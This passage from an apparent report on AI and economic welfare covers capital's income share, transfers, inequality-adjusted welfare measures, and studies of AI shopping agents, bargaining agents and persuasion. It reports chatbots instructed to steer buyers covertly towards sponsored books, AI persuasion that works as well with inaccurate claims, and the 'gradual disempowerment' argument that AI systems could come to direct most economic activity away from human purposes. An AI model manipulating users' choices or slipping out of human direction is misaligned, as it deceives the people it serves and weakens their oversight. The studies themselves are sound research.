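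Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income could rise from 30% to 70% and stop there. He argues that it would reach 100% only if machines and people were perfect substitutes or capital grew forever. People build more machines only while the yearly return covers the value machines lose plus the reward people need for waiting to spend their money, perhaps 3%. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year as better hardware replaces it. New machines would then have to return more than 33% a year, however many already existed.

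This is also a good objection to Restrepo, who assumes that compute grows without limit and does not ask who would pay for it. But the progress that makes old machines obsolete also lets each dollar of savings buy more computing, and Albrecht acknowledges that cheaper machines would lower the return savers need. He is less convincing when he says that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's model, people and compute are perfect substitutes at a fixed rate, yet the wage stays positive and the labour share falls only as compute grows.

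Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the tax takes half the return, they will fund only machines that return at least 10%. Firms then have fewer machines, and wages fall. A tax that every country adopted would stop owners from escaping it by moving their money abroad, but they could still spend the money instead of investing it.

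This matters less as people earn less from work. If the tax lowered wages by 20%, the example household would lose $12,000 at the start but only $1,200 afterwards, which a modest transfer could cover. Mowshowitz similarly replies that it makes little sense to worry about wages in a world where capital has replaced labour. Albrecht's warning applies most strongly to the years before that, when most households would still live on their pay.

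Trammell and Patel have since added that a flat tax on consumption, paid out in equal sums, would not discourage saving in the kind of economy they describe. It would make what people can spend more equal, but ownership of capital would keep getting more concentrated. Mowshowitz wouldn't be very troubled by this, since he cares more about whether everyone has plenty than about who owns the rest, though he agrees that great wealth can turn into political power.

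### Transfers and who can withdraw them

Restrepo mentions two ways to share the income from compute. A government could pay everyone a universal income, or it could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. A third option is to give each person an allowance of computing time to use or sell. All three might be worth the same in the first year, but different people would have the power to take each one away.

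| Form of transfer | Who can withdraw it | What else could reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payment | The legislature, in an ordinary budget | Rising rents, or taxpayers moving their capital abroad |
| Dividend from a public fund | The government, by cutting the payout or spending the fund | Poor investments |
| Shares in the recipient's own name | A government that confiscates them | The recipient selling them |
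| Compute allowance | The government, or the company that runs the data centres | A fall in the price of compute |

A household that has to pay rent benefits most from cash, but cash payments depend on the government collecting enough tax every year. Trammell and Patel expect tax collection to become harder. They imagine an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The second country would have twice as much capital as the first after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but after one year if it earns 100%.

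Taxing land avoids this problem because nobody can move land. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources, excluding urban land, earn only about 5% of the world's income, so a tax on that income can't raise more than that.

A public fund can keep paying when tax receipts fall, though a government short of money may be tempted to spend it. Shares in people's own names are harder to take back, because the government would have to confiscate property instead of passing a smaller budget. Trammell and Patel favour spreading ownership partly because it also spreads power. They recognise that some people would sell their shares and leave themselves and their heirs with nothing, and suggest that people's spending might need to be limited.

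A compute allowance is the least directly related to a household's needs. The household would have to sell some of it to pay for housing. If the price of compute halves, an $18,000 allowance becomes worth $9,000, while the rent stays the same. The company that runs the machines could also change the terms of use or close the account.

Mowshowitz argues that transfers to people with no economic or political leverage are charity, whatever their legal form. He also thinks they would be cheap, since a very small tax on a very rich economy could support everyone.

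### Measuring income when one person gains most of it

In a hypothetical group of ten people, each has an income of $60,000. After automation, one owns most of the machines and receives $2 million, and the other nine receive $24,000 each. Mean income rises from $60,000 to $221,600, although nine of the ten have lost 60% of their income.

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure that takes this into account, the equally distributed equivalent. It is the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as the actual distribution:

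equally distributed equivalent = [(1/n) × Σ y^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here n is the number of people, y is each person's income, and ε is inequality aversion, which sets how much less an extra dollar counts when it goes to someone richer. When ε is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which corresponds to logarithmic utility: doubling anyone's income counts as the same gain, whether they start with $24,000 or $2 million. For the ten people,

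(2,000,000 × 24,000⁹)^(1/10) ≈ $37,400

By this measure, the group is 38% worse off. Other values of ε give very different results.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Equally distributed equivalent | Dollars to the owner that count as much as $1 to one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $221,600 | 1 |
| 0.5 | $78,900 | 9 |
| 1 | $37,400 | 83 |
| 2 | $26,600 | 6,900 |

Data alone can't settle the choice of ε, because ε may describe how quickly money loses its value to a person as they get richer, or express a moral view that helping the worse-off matters more. The easiest way to choose ε is to use the last column. The change counts as an improvement only if ε is below about 0.64, which means that $1 to one of the nine matters less than $17 to the owner. Anyone who thinks it matters more should conclude that the group has lost. Logarithmic utility (ε = 1) is a reasonable starting point, but it would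 be wise to report the results for 0.5 and 2 as well.

These figures use money incomes, so they leave out the change in prices. If everyone has the constant spending shares of the earlier example, the nine have equivalent incomes of $70,800 and the equally distributed equivalent is about $110,000. If half of the original housing and energy is a necessity, the nine have equivalent incomes of $33,200 and the owner has $8 million, which makes the equally distributed equivalent about $57,500. That is 4% below the starting point, although nine people out of ten have lost 45%. With ε at 2, the equally distributed equivalent in this second case would be $36,900. The median would show the loss to the nine directly, so it is worth publishing next to any average.

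The measure also distinguishes between 40% unemployment and a three-day working week. Fortune (2026) reports an economist's claim that they are the same thing, and both do cut total work by 40%. But if ten workers earned $60,000 each, unemployment would leave six with $60,000 and four with nothing, whereas the short week would leave everyone with $36,000. The mean is $36,000 in both cases. Under logarithmic utility, the equally distributed equivalent is $36,000 with the short week and zero with unemployment. Zero is too extreme because most people without work have savings, benefits or relatives, so the formula should use incomes after transfers.

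### Testing the GAGI index

Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a simpler index for monitoring how automation affects welfare. GAGI stands for Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index. For each country and year, it is

(1 − Gini coefficient) × GDP per person ÷ consumer price index

divided by the value of the same expression in 2010. A result above 1 is supposed to mean that people are better off than in 2010. All the inputs are public, so anyone can check the calculation.

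For the ten people, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.80. Leaving out prices, GAGI falls from 1 to 0.73, which is sensible. But if the owner's income then doubles to $4 million while the other nine still have $24,000, GAGI rises to 1.06, so the group appears better off than at the start. Atkinson's measure with logarithmic utility rises only from $37,400 to $40,000. The measures differ because (1 − Gini) weights people by their rank, and the richest person's weight doesn't shrink as they get richer. In a group of ten, each extra $100 for the owner adds $1 to the adjusted average.

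A more serious problem is that Kandasamy adjusts for inflation twice. The index takes GDP per person in constant dollars, which is already adjusted for inflation, and then divides it by consumer prices. If all prices rose by 25% and everyone went on producing and buying exactly the same things, GAGI would fall to 0.80. When AI makes things cheaper, the index overstates the gain by counting it twice.

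Kandasamy defends the second adjustment by pointing out, correctly, that the two price indices cover different baskets. Dividing GDP in current dollars by consumer prices would account for this difference. He calls that calculation a useful check but has not run it, and he expects the effect to be small compared with that of inequality.

His American figures suggest the opposite. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers GAGI by 3%. Consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers GAGI by 20%. So his main finding, that GAGI has fallen further behind GDP in every G7 country since 2022, may mostly reflect the inflation of those years. Kandasamy says that the data don't show that AI caused the gap and that his warning threshold of 0.85 is purely indicative. The index needs a single adjustment for inflation before anyone uses it to set policy.

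### Whether lost wages would cause a collapse in demand

If most people lose their wages, who will buy what the machines make? In February 2026, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah, alarmed investors with a scenario in which AI is, in Brady's (2026) words, "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Unemployment reaches 10% in the scenario (Albrecht, 2026, *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*).

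*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason why firms might replace workers with AI even if this reduces their own sales. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and spends it evenly at ten firms. One of the firms replaces her with AI services that cost $10,000. It saves $50,000 and loses $6,000 in sales, so it gains $44,000, but the other nine firms lose $54,000 in sales between them. If all ten firms do the same, sales fall at every one of them.

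This leaves out what happens to the $60,000. The firm's owners now have $50,000 of it and the AI supplier has $10,000, and they can spend it too. *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes in the main version of its model that owners spend nothing on the firms' products, which helps isolate the effect but excludes the spending that could most obviously offset it.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) includes some spending by owners in its model, which Chen calls a stress test rather than a forecast. In his equation, the spending rates of workers and owners add up to one, so if workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive, owners spend 10 cents. A fall in the labour share from 60% to 40% then cuts consumption from 58% of output to 42%. If owners spent 50 cents instead, and workers still spent 90, consumption would fall only from 74% to 66%. Much of the collapse in the model therefore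 depends on the assumption that owners spend very little.

Owners can also invest what they don't consume. Building a data centre or a robot factory creates demand just as buying groceries does. In the ten-person example, the nine together have $324,000 less to spend, while the owner has $1.94 million more. Total spending doesn't fall if the owner spends or invests a sixth of the gain. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas concludes that demand collapses only if most people can't afford what firms produce and the people who can afford it already have all they want. Firms would then cut production and investment.

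Lower prices can also fill the gap, because people with less money can still buy more of whatever has become cheap. Chen accepts this but gives three reasons lower prices might not be enough. Companies with little competition might keep the savings as profit, households might spend most of their money on things like housing that AI doesn't make cheaper, and debts don't shrink when prices fall. A $12,000 mortgage payment takes 20% of the example household's original income but half of its later income.

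Debt is the most plausible cause of a sudden slump. Chen considers a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments. In his formula, a permanent 20% loss of income raises the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year from about 2% to 18%. If many borrowers lost their wages at once, banks could cut lending before owners found new things to invest in. A central bank could respond by cutting interest rates, and a government by paying transfers.

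Early data gave the Citrini scenario little support. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, blamed the alarm on ignorance of basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026). It pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year before (IBTimes UK, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*, 2026). That figure covers one occupation at an early stage, so we can't use it to predict what would happen under full automation.

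Even if demand never collapsed, the nine people would still have $24,000 each. The economy would produce more of what the owner wanted, such as rockets or data centres, and less of what the nine used to buy. So even when total spending shows that firms have customers, most people may not be doing well.

### The labour share and household spending in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0% of the nonfarm business sector's output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) puts their average share so far this decade at about 55.6%.

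Quarter-to-quarter changes in the share are unreliable because BLS revises its figures. BLS first put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1%, according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*. By the time it released the second-quarter figure of 52.9%, it had revised the first-quarter figure down to 53.7%, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). The third-quarter share of 53.0% can be a record low only if BLS has since revised the second-quarter figure up.

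The decline also began long before AI could do much office work. Kandasamy cites a fall in the business-sector share from 63.3% in 2000 to 59.1% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Daily Sabah attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to companies moving factory jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. By workers' own estimates, AI saves 2.2% of all work hours, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the fall so far.

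The Tribune reports that hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. The series counts a chief executive's salary as labour income, so it doesn't show how ordinary workers fared compared with highly paid ones.

Some economists still worry about demand because high earners account for so much of consumer spending. Chen cites estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for between 47% and 65% of it, depending on the survey. Many of them do office work that AI might take over. If the top fifth lost 10% of their income and cut their spending to match, total consumer spending would fall by roughly 5% to 6%. However, the estimates come from 2023 and don't separate spending out of wages from spending out of dividends, so they don't show how much rich households would spend if their income came from shares instead of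 jobs.

Chen also found that, across 22 broad groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But the same was true between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and the difference between the two periods was too small to rule out chance.

Employers are citing AI as a reason for more job cuts. According to figures Kandasamy cites from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, they attributed 4,247 announced cuts to AI in 2023, 54,836 in 2025 and 27,645 in the first three months of 2026. Employers choose which reason to give, and may prefer to cite AI rather than weak sales. The numbers are also small compared with the 1.6 million people who, according to The Tribune, were laid off or discharged in September 2026 alone.

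## Checking whether purchases reflect what people want

Income makes a household better off only if its members spend it on things they want. Economists usually assume that they do, and infer what people want from what they buy. That inference becomes less reliable when an AI system chooses what to buy or has changed what the person wants.

### Revealed preference

Nobody can observe a person's satisfaction directly, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from their choices instead. If someone buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they reveal that they prefer A. If they later buy B when they could have afforded A, no fixed ranking of the baskets explains both choices.

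This is why the example household must be better off if it keeps its $60,000. It can still afford its old basket, so if it buys something else, it shows that it prefers the new basket.

That conclusion holds only if the members, besides choosing consistently, chose for themselves, knew roughly what the alternatives were, and wanted the result for reasons they would still accept on reflection. People already fall short of these conditions, for example when someone trying to quit smoking buys cigarettes. Economists mostly accept these exceptions because people usually know more about their own wants than any official does.

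An AI buyer could pass every test of consistency and still not buy what its owner wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which language models choose much as textbook consumers do, and other work disputing whether the models' preferences are stable. Even if they were stable, the purchases would reveal how the agent ranks the options, which may differ from how its owner ranks them.

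### Wrong purchases and wrong prices

Hadfield and Koh point out that the owner of an AI buying agent can't write instructions for every possible purchase, just as two companies can't write a contract that covers every possible event. The agent has to fill the gaps, and sometimes it will fill them wrongly.

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, its owner gets something worse than they could have had for the same money. There can also be a market-wide loss, depending on whether different agents make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people want a jacket, half of them prefer wool and half prefer nylon, and AI agents get 100 of the purchases wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 50 people who prefer wool get nylon and about 50 who prefer nylon get wool. Shops still sell about 500 of each, so total sales and prices still reflect what people want.

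If all 100 mistakes favour nylon, the shops sell 600 nylon jackets and 400 wool ones. Nylon becomes more expensive and some wool producers may close, so even people who do their own shopping are worse off. A statistician who took spending shares from these sales would also give nylon too much weight in a price index.

According to Hadfield and Koh, prices still reflect what people want if each consumer is too small to affect prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent when millions of people use the same few models. A company that could influence one of those models could push the purchases of all the model's users in the same direction.

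But mistakes can also help consumers. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which agents' errors change demand in a way that lowers prices, and consumers gain overall, even counting their losses from the errors. To see how this could happen, suppose an online course costs nothing to supply to one more person. Sixty people value it at $100 and forty value it at $50. The seller would earn $6,000 by charging $100 and $5,000 by charging $50, so it charges $100, and no buyer pays less than the course is worth to them.

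Now suppose AI buyers acting for 30 of the 60 wrongly value the course at $50. At $100 the seller would earn only $3,000, so it cuts the price to $50 and sells to everyone. The 60 people who value the course most gain $50 each, including those whose AI buyers undervalued it.

This works only if the seller has some control over the price and the agents underrate the course. If agents instead overrated it for the other 40 people, the seller would keep the price at $100 and each of the 40 would lose $50. In a competitive market, where prices are already close to costs, there would be little to gain from agents' errors in either direction.

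Small errors in how an AI represents a person matter more when a choice has many aspects. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a good match for their owners. If enough characteristics matter, even slightly inaccurate clones find worse matches than people would by meeting just two others themselves.

### What AI shopping agents choose

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online shop to study what AI agents buy and why. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four, and the researchers randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. They asked each agent to choose for a typical person with no particular requirements.

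It is hard to call a choice wrong without knowing what the buyer wants, so some tests used products that were identical except in one respect. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product rated 0.1 higher in 29% of trials.

The labels had large effects on the models' choices. The table shows how often each model would choose a product after one change, if it chose that product 10% of the time without the change.

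| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the two in the middle and Gemini those towards the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

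These errors are correlated across users because everyone who uses the same model on the same page gets the same bias. An update can change that bias for all of them at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top row.

Sellers can also learn what makes the agents choose a product. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. In three-quarters of the tests this had no clear effect, but in the rest the product gained market share, by almost 24 percentage points in one case. The product itself did not change, so it can't explain the gains.

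All these models are more than a year old, and newer releases in the study generally made fewer mistakes than older ones. The study shows that agents' purchases depend on things unrelated to what their owners want. It doesn't show that agents choose worse than people do, because it did not test people in the same shop, and human shoppers also favour products at the top of a page.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some AI agents act for customers and others for restaurants and building contractors. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results became much worse as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first offer, which gave a quick reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. Sellers in such a market would therefore have more reason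 to reply faster than to improve what they sell.

### Bargaining with stronger and weaker agents

Agents can also differ in how good a deal they get. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models bargained on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

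One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase matched his taste very well, but he probably would not have made it himself.

The company ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

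People with Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

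Instructions didn't make up for a weaker model either. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no clear advantage once Anthropic accounted for their higher starting prices. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading second-hand goods with colleagues, so the gap between stronger and weaker models could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

If it did carry over to other purchases, price indices could miss it. Suppose the example household spends $4,800 of its $24,000 on services from people, and its agent bargains over the prices. If the household pays 12% more than one with a better agent pays for the same services, it loses about $510 a year. An index based on average prices would show the same cost of living for both households.

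### When AI changes what people want

Replacing a weak agent with a strong one doesn't help if an AI system has already influenced what its owner wants. Similarly, parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants. They may use pressure or tricks, but often pointing out a consequence or introducing something new is enough. The child also knows much less about the world and would be easy to exploit. For these reasons, people don't judge children's welfare only by what they ask for in a shop, and the law restricts what others may sell them.

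Adults using AI systems far more capable than themselves could end up in a position similar to that of children. The comparison has limits, because most parents care about their children, whereas a company's AI system may serve the company's interests. Adults can also get a second opinion, possibly from another AI system. Researchers can measure how much today's systems can change what people want.

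In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read eBooks to choose a book to receive. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table shows the average score.

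| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

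The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot expressed doubts about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Shoppers are unlikely to recognise this as advertising, because the chatbot need not exaggerate anything about the sponsored book.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between those who had faced persuasion and those who hadn't. Participants could choose again after learning which books were sponsored. In the three groups that had faced persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a seventh.

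Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But the test shows only whether a book was worth more than $1 to its reader, not whether the reader would have liked another book better. Most participants preferred the dollar, so they may not have cared much which book they chose. The results are strong evidence that chatbots can redirect purchases, but they only weakly indicate how much buyers lose.

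In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

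| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after about eight hours of practice with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said, they remained 4.1 points behind. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' own and at the same pace. Its average number of factual claims per conversation then fell from about 37 to 12, which suggests that it had won mainly by supplying more information.

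Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A change of mind is therefore not evidence that someone has become better informed, so we can't assume that their new opinion is a better guide to their welfare than the old one.

In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

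Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

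This is much weaker than the power parents have over small children. The participants were also paid volunteers, talking by text to strangers about low-stakes matters. But a brief change in what someone wants is enough to sell them a long contract. An assistant that people talk to every day could also renew the effect before it faded, though the study did not test repeated conversations.

### The first welfare theorem with AI delegates

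The first welfare theorem is economists' most general argument that markets give people what they want. It assumes that everything people care about has a price, that nobody is big enough to influence prices, and that people buy what is best for them and would always like a little more of something. Under these assumptions, when supply equals demand, no other arrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient, but it needn't be fair. For example, one owner could receive $2 million while nine other people receive $24,000 each.

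The proof starts from revealed preference. If someone prefers another basket to the one they bought, it must cost more than they spent, or they would have bought it. An arrangement that made someone better off and nobody worse off would therefore cost more, at those prices, than everything the economy can produce, which is impossible. The first step can fail when an AI does the buying, because its owner might prefer a basket they could have afforded.

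In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) restates the theorem to cover economies with AI delegates, his term for AI systems that choose for someone else. He adds three things that the original theorem takes for granted.

One is a list of whose welfare counts. Before trading begins, each AI system must have a status as a tool, a delegate or something whose own welfare matters. Humans always count. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system does, but two evaluators who disagreed about whether one did could also disagree about whether the same economy was efficient.

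He also measures how far a delegate's aim departs from its owner's interest. If W is how good an option is for the owner and U is the score the delegate gives it, the divergence is

D = U − W

The delegate picks the option with the highest U, so its choice scores at least as well on U as the owner's best option does. Replacing U with W + D and rearranging gives

W(best) − W(chosen) ≤ D(chosen) − D(best)

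Suppose a flat near relatives is worth 10 to the household and a larger one far away is worth 6, but the delegate scores them 7 and 8. It rents the larger flat, and the household loses 4. The divergence is 2 for the chosen flat and −3 for the better one, so the formula gives an upper limit of 5 on the loss. A delegate whose scores are always nearly right can't do much harm in one choice. But applying the formula requires measuring U and W on the same scale, and nobody can observe W directly.

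The last addition concerns rights over one's own decisions, which Perrier treats as both part of welfare and a condition for choosing well. Some rights may have a price, while others are assigned to people or protected by law. The theorem compares only arrangements that leave the assigned and protected rights unchanged, so it can't show whether everyone would be better off with a new right, such as a right to deal with a seller without an AI system in between.

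Perrier proves that an economy is efficient if it meets all his conditions, but he doesn't show that any real economy does. Some of the conditions are very demanding. Nobody may manipulate another person's beliefs or wants without paying compensation or facing regulation, and buyers must be able to verify what they are getting. If a delegate's aim differs from its owner's, some charge or penalty must lead it to choose what the owner would have chosen. Requiring all this comes close to assuming that purchases already reflect what people want.

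Perrier's theorem is most useful as a list of conditions to check. If one fails, the outcome might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier also leaves open whether an equilibrium that meets all the conditions exists, and what the best policy is when some of them can't be met.

### Checks an evaluator can run

The most direct check is to compare an AI agent's purchases with what its owner would choose when well informed. An evaluator picks some purchases at random and shows the owner each one alongside the main alternatives, with prices and any sponsorship, without revealing which the agent bought. If the owner prefers an option the agent didn't buy, the evaluator asks how much they would pay to swap. The answers are more reliable if the owner sometimes has to pay the amount they name.

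Suppose the example household's agent makes 400 purchases a year and the evaluator checks 40. In six cases, the household would have chosen something else and would pay $10 on average to have it instead. At that rate, the household loses $600 a year across 60 purchases, or 2.5% of its $24,000 income. Because the evaluator checked only 40 purchases, the true annual loss could plausibly be from about $280 to $1,160. The evaluator should subtract the loss from the household's income before adjusting for prices, then consider whether the agent saves enough time or money to make up for it.

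This measures only the direct loss. To find out whether prices still reflect what people want, the evaluator has to check whether agents' mistakes across many owners favour the same brands or marketplaces. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent testers publish a profile of each agent, showing how it responds to position, price, ratings and labels. Testers would have to update it whenever the model changed.

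Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect a weak agent, since the employees represented by Haiku were as satisfied as those represented by Opus. A better test is to have a second agent negotiate for the same item and compare the prices.

Measuring the effect of persuasion requires a comparison with people who weren't exposed to it. Asking buyers to choose again after they learn about a sponsor is useful, but it misses anyone who has come to like what the chatbot promoted. An evaluator can instead randomly give some shoppers a chatbot with neutral instructions, as Salvi and colleagues did, and compare the two groups' purchases. Asking both groups to choose again a few months later would show which wants had lasted.

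In each case the evaluator needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the AI being tested. If the owner learns about the alternatives from the same assistant that made the purchase, they may agree with its choice only because it described the other options badly.

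## Testing whether human claims still direct the economy

Even if every AI buyer chose exactly what its owner wanted, people might direct very little of the economy. Most spending could come from AI-run businesses buying things that no person uses or asked for. Whether people were rich or poor, their purchasing power this year would not show whether anyone will honour their claims next year.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

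*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Its economic argument starts with why markets serve people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the buyer has money because other people pay for the buyer's own work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP. The paper puts labour's share at around 60% for over a century, somewhat above the latest official figures for nonfarm business.

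If AI systems take over the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers. Unless people receive dividends or transfers, they have less to spend, so boycotts and careful shopping have less effect. Strikes and refusals to work for a company also lose their power, because the company can use AI instead. AI systems also make more of the decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment.

Competition makes this hard to resist. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose to one that doesn't. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to do, which gives employers another reason to use machines.

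In the last step, the economy keeps growing while more of its activity serves purposes other than human ones. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that almost all economic activity might eventually go into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no person understands or needs.

The early steps are plausible and partly familiar from debates about automation. The last step needs more support, because a fall in wages moves income from workers to owners, who are also people. Human direction of the economy would shrink only if AI systems controlled spending that no person effectively controls. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over whether that would happen.

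### Richer people with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy is rich overall.

To see how the first could happen, suppose people initially direct $95 of every $100 of spending and AI systems direct the other $5. Suppose also that human-directed spending grows by 3% a year after inflation, and AI-directed spending by 20%. These growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

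| Year | Human-directed spending | AI-directed spending | Human share | Growth of the whole economy in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $95 | $5 | 95% | 3.9% |
| 10 | $128 | $31 | 80% | 6.3% |
| 20 | $172 | $192 | 47% | 12.0% |
| 30 | $231 | $1,187 | 16% | 17.2% |

After 20 years, human purchasing power is up 81%, but the human share of spending has fallen to 47%. Anyone following GDP would see growth accelerate every year.

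A falling share doesn't harm people by itself. If a neighbouring country grows faster than yours, your country's share of world output falls, but you may be better off for having a richer trading partner. A baker will keep selling bread to people who pay more than it costs to make, however much AI systems spend on other things. If the price index is right, the 81% gain already accounts for AI buyers making land and energy more expensive.

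The share matters when people and AI systems compete for influence. Suppose both groups spend 1% of their budgets on lobbying, and each group's influence depends on its share of total lobbying spending. After 20 years, people spend 81% more on lobbying than at the start but have half as much influence. They might then lose a vote on zoning, pensions or who may own a power station, and so lose some of the purchasing power they had gained.

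It also matters whether people share costs with AI-run businesses. Suppose a railway costs $100 million a year to maintain, of which passengers pay $30 million and AI-run freight companies pay $70 million. If the freight companies build their own line, passengers must pay more than three times as much or lose the railway. Kulveit and colleagues worry that markets could similarly stop maintaining supply chains that people need. The danger is real, but in this example it comes from losing customers who shared the cost, and it could happen whether the human share of spending was 90% or 10%.

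Whether people lose anything beyond this depends on what welfare is. If it is the satisfaction of preferences, a person who wants only a comfortable home and good company loses nothing when AI systems direct most of the economy, as long as both are secure. Someone who wants their society to preserve a forest or settle another planet may lose a great deal. On a capabilities account, being able to influence the future of one's society is part of a good life, so losing that ability harms even people who never complain. Kulveit and colleagues take a similar view. They would count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell.

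### Ely and Szentes on machines that copy themselves

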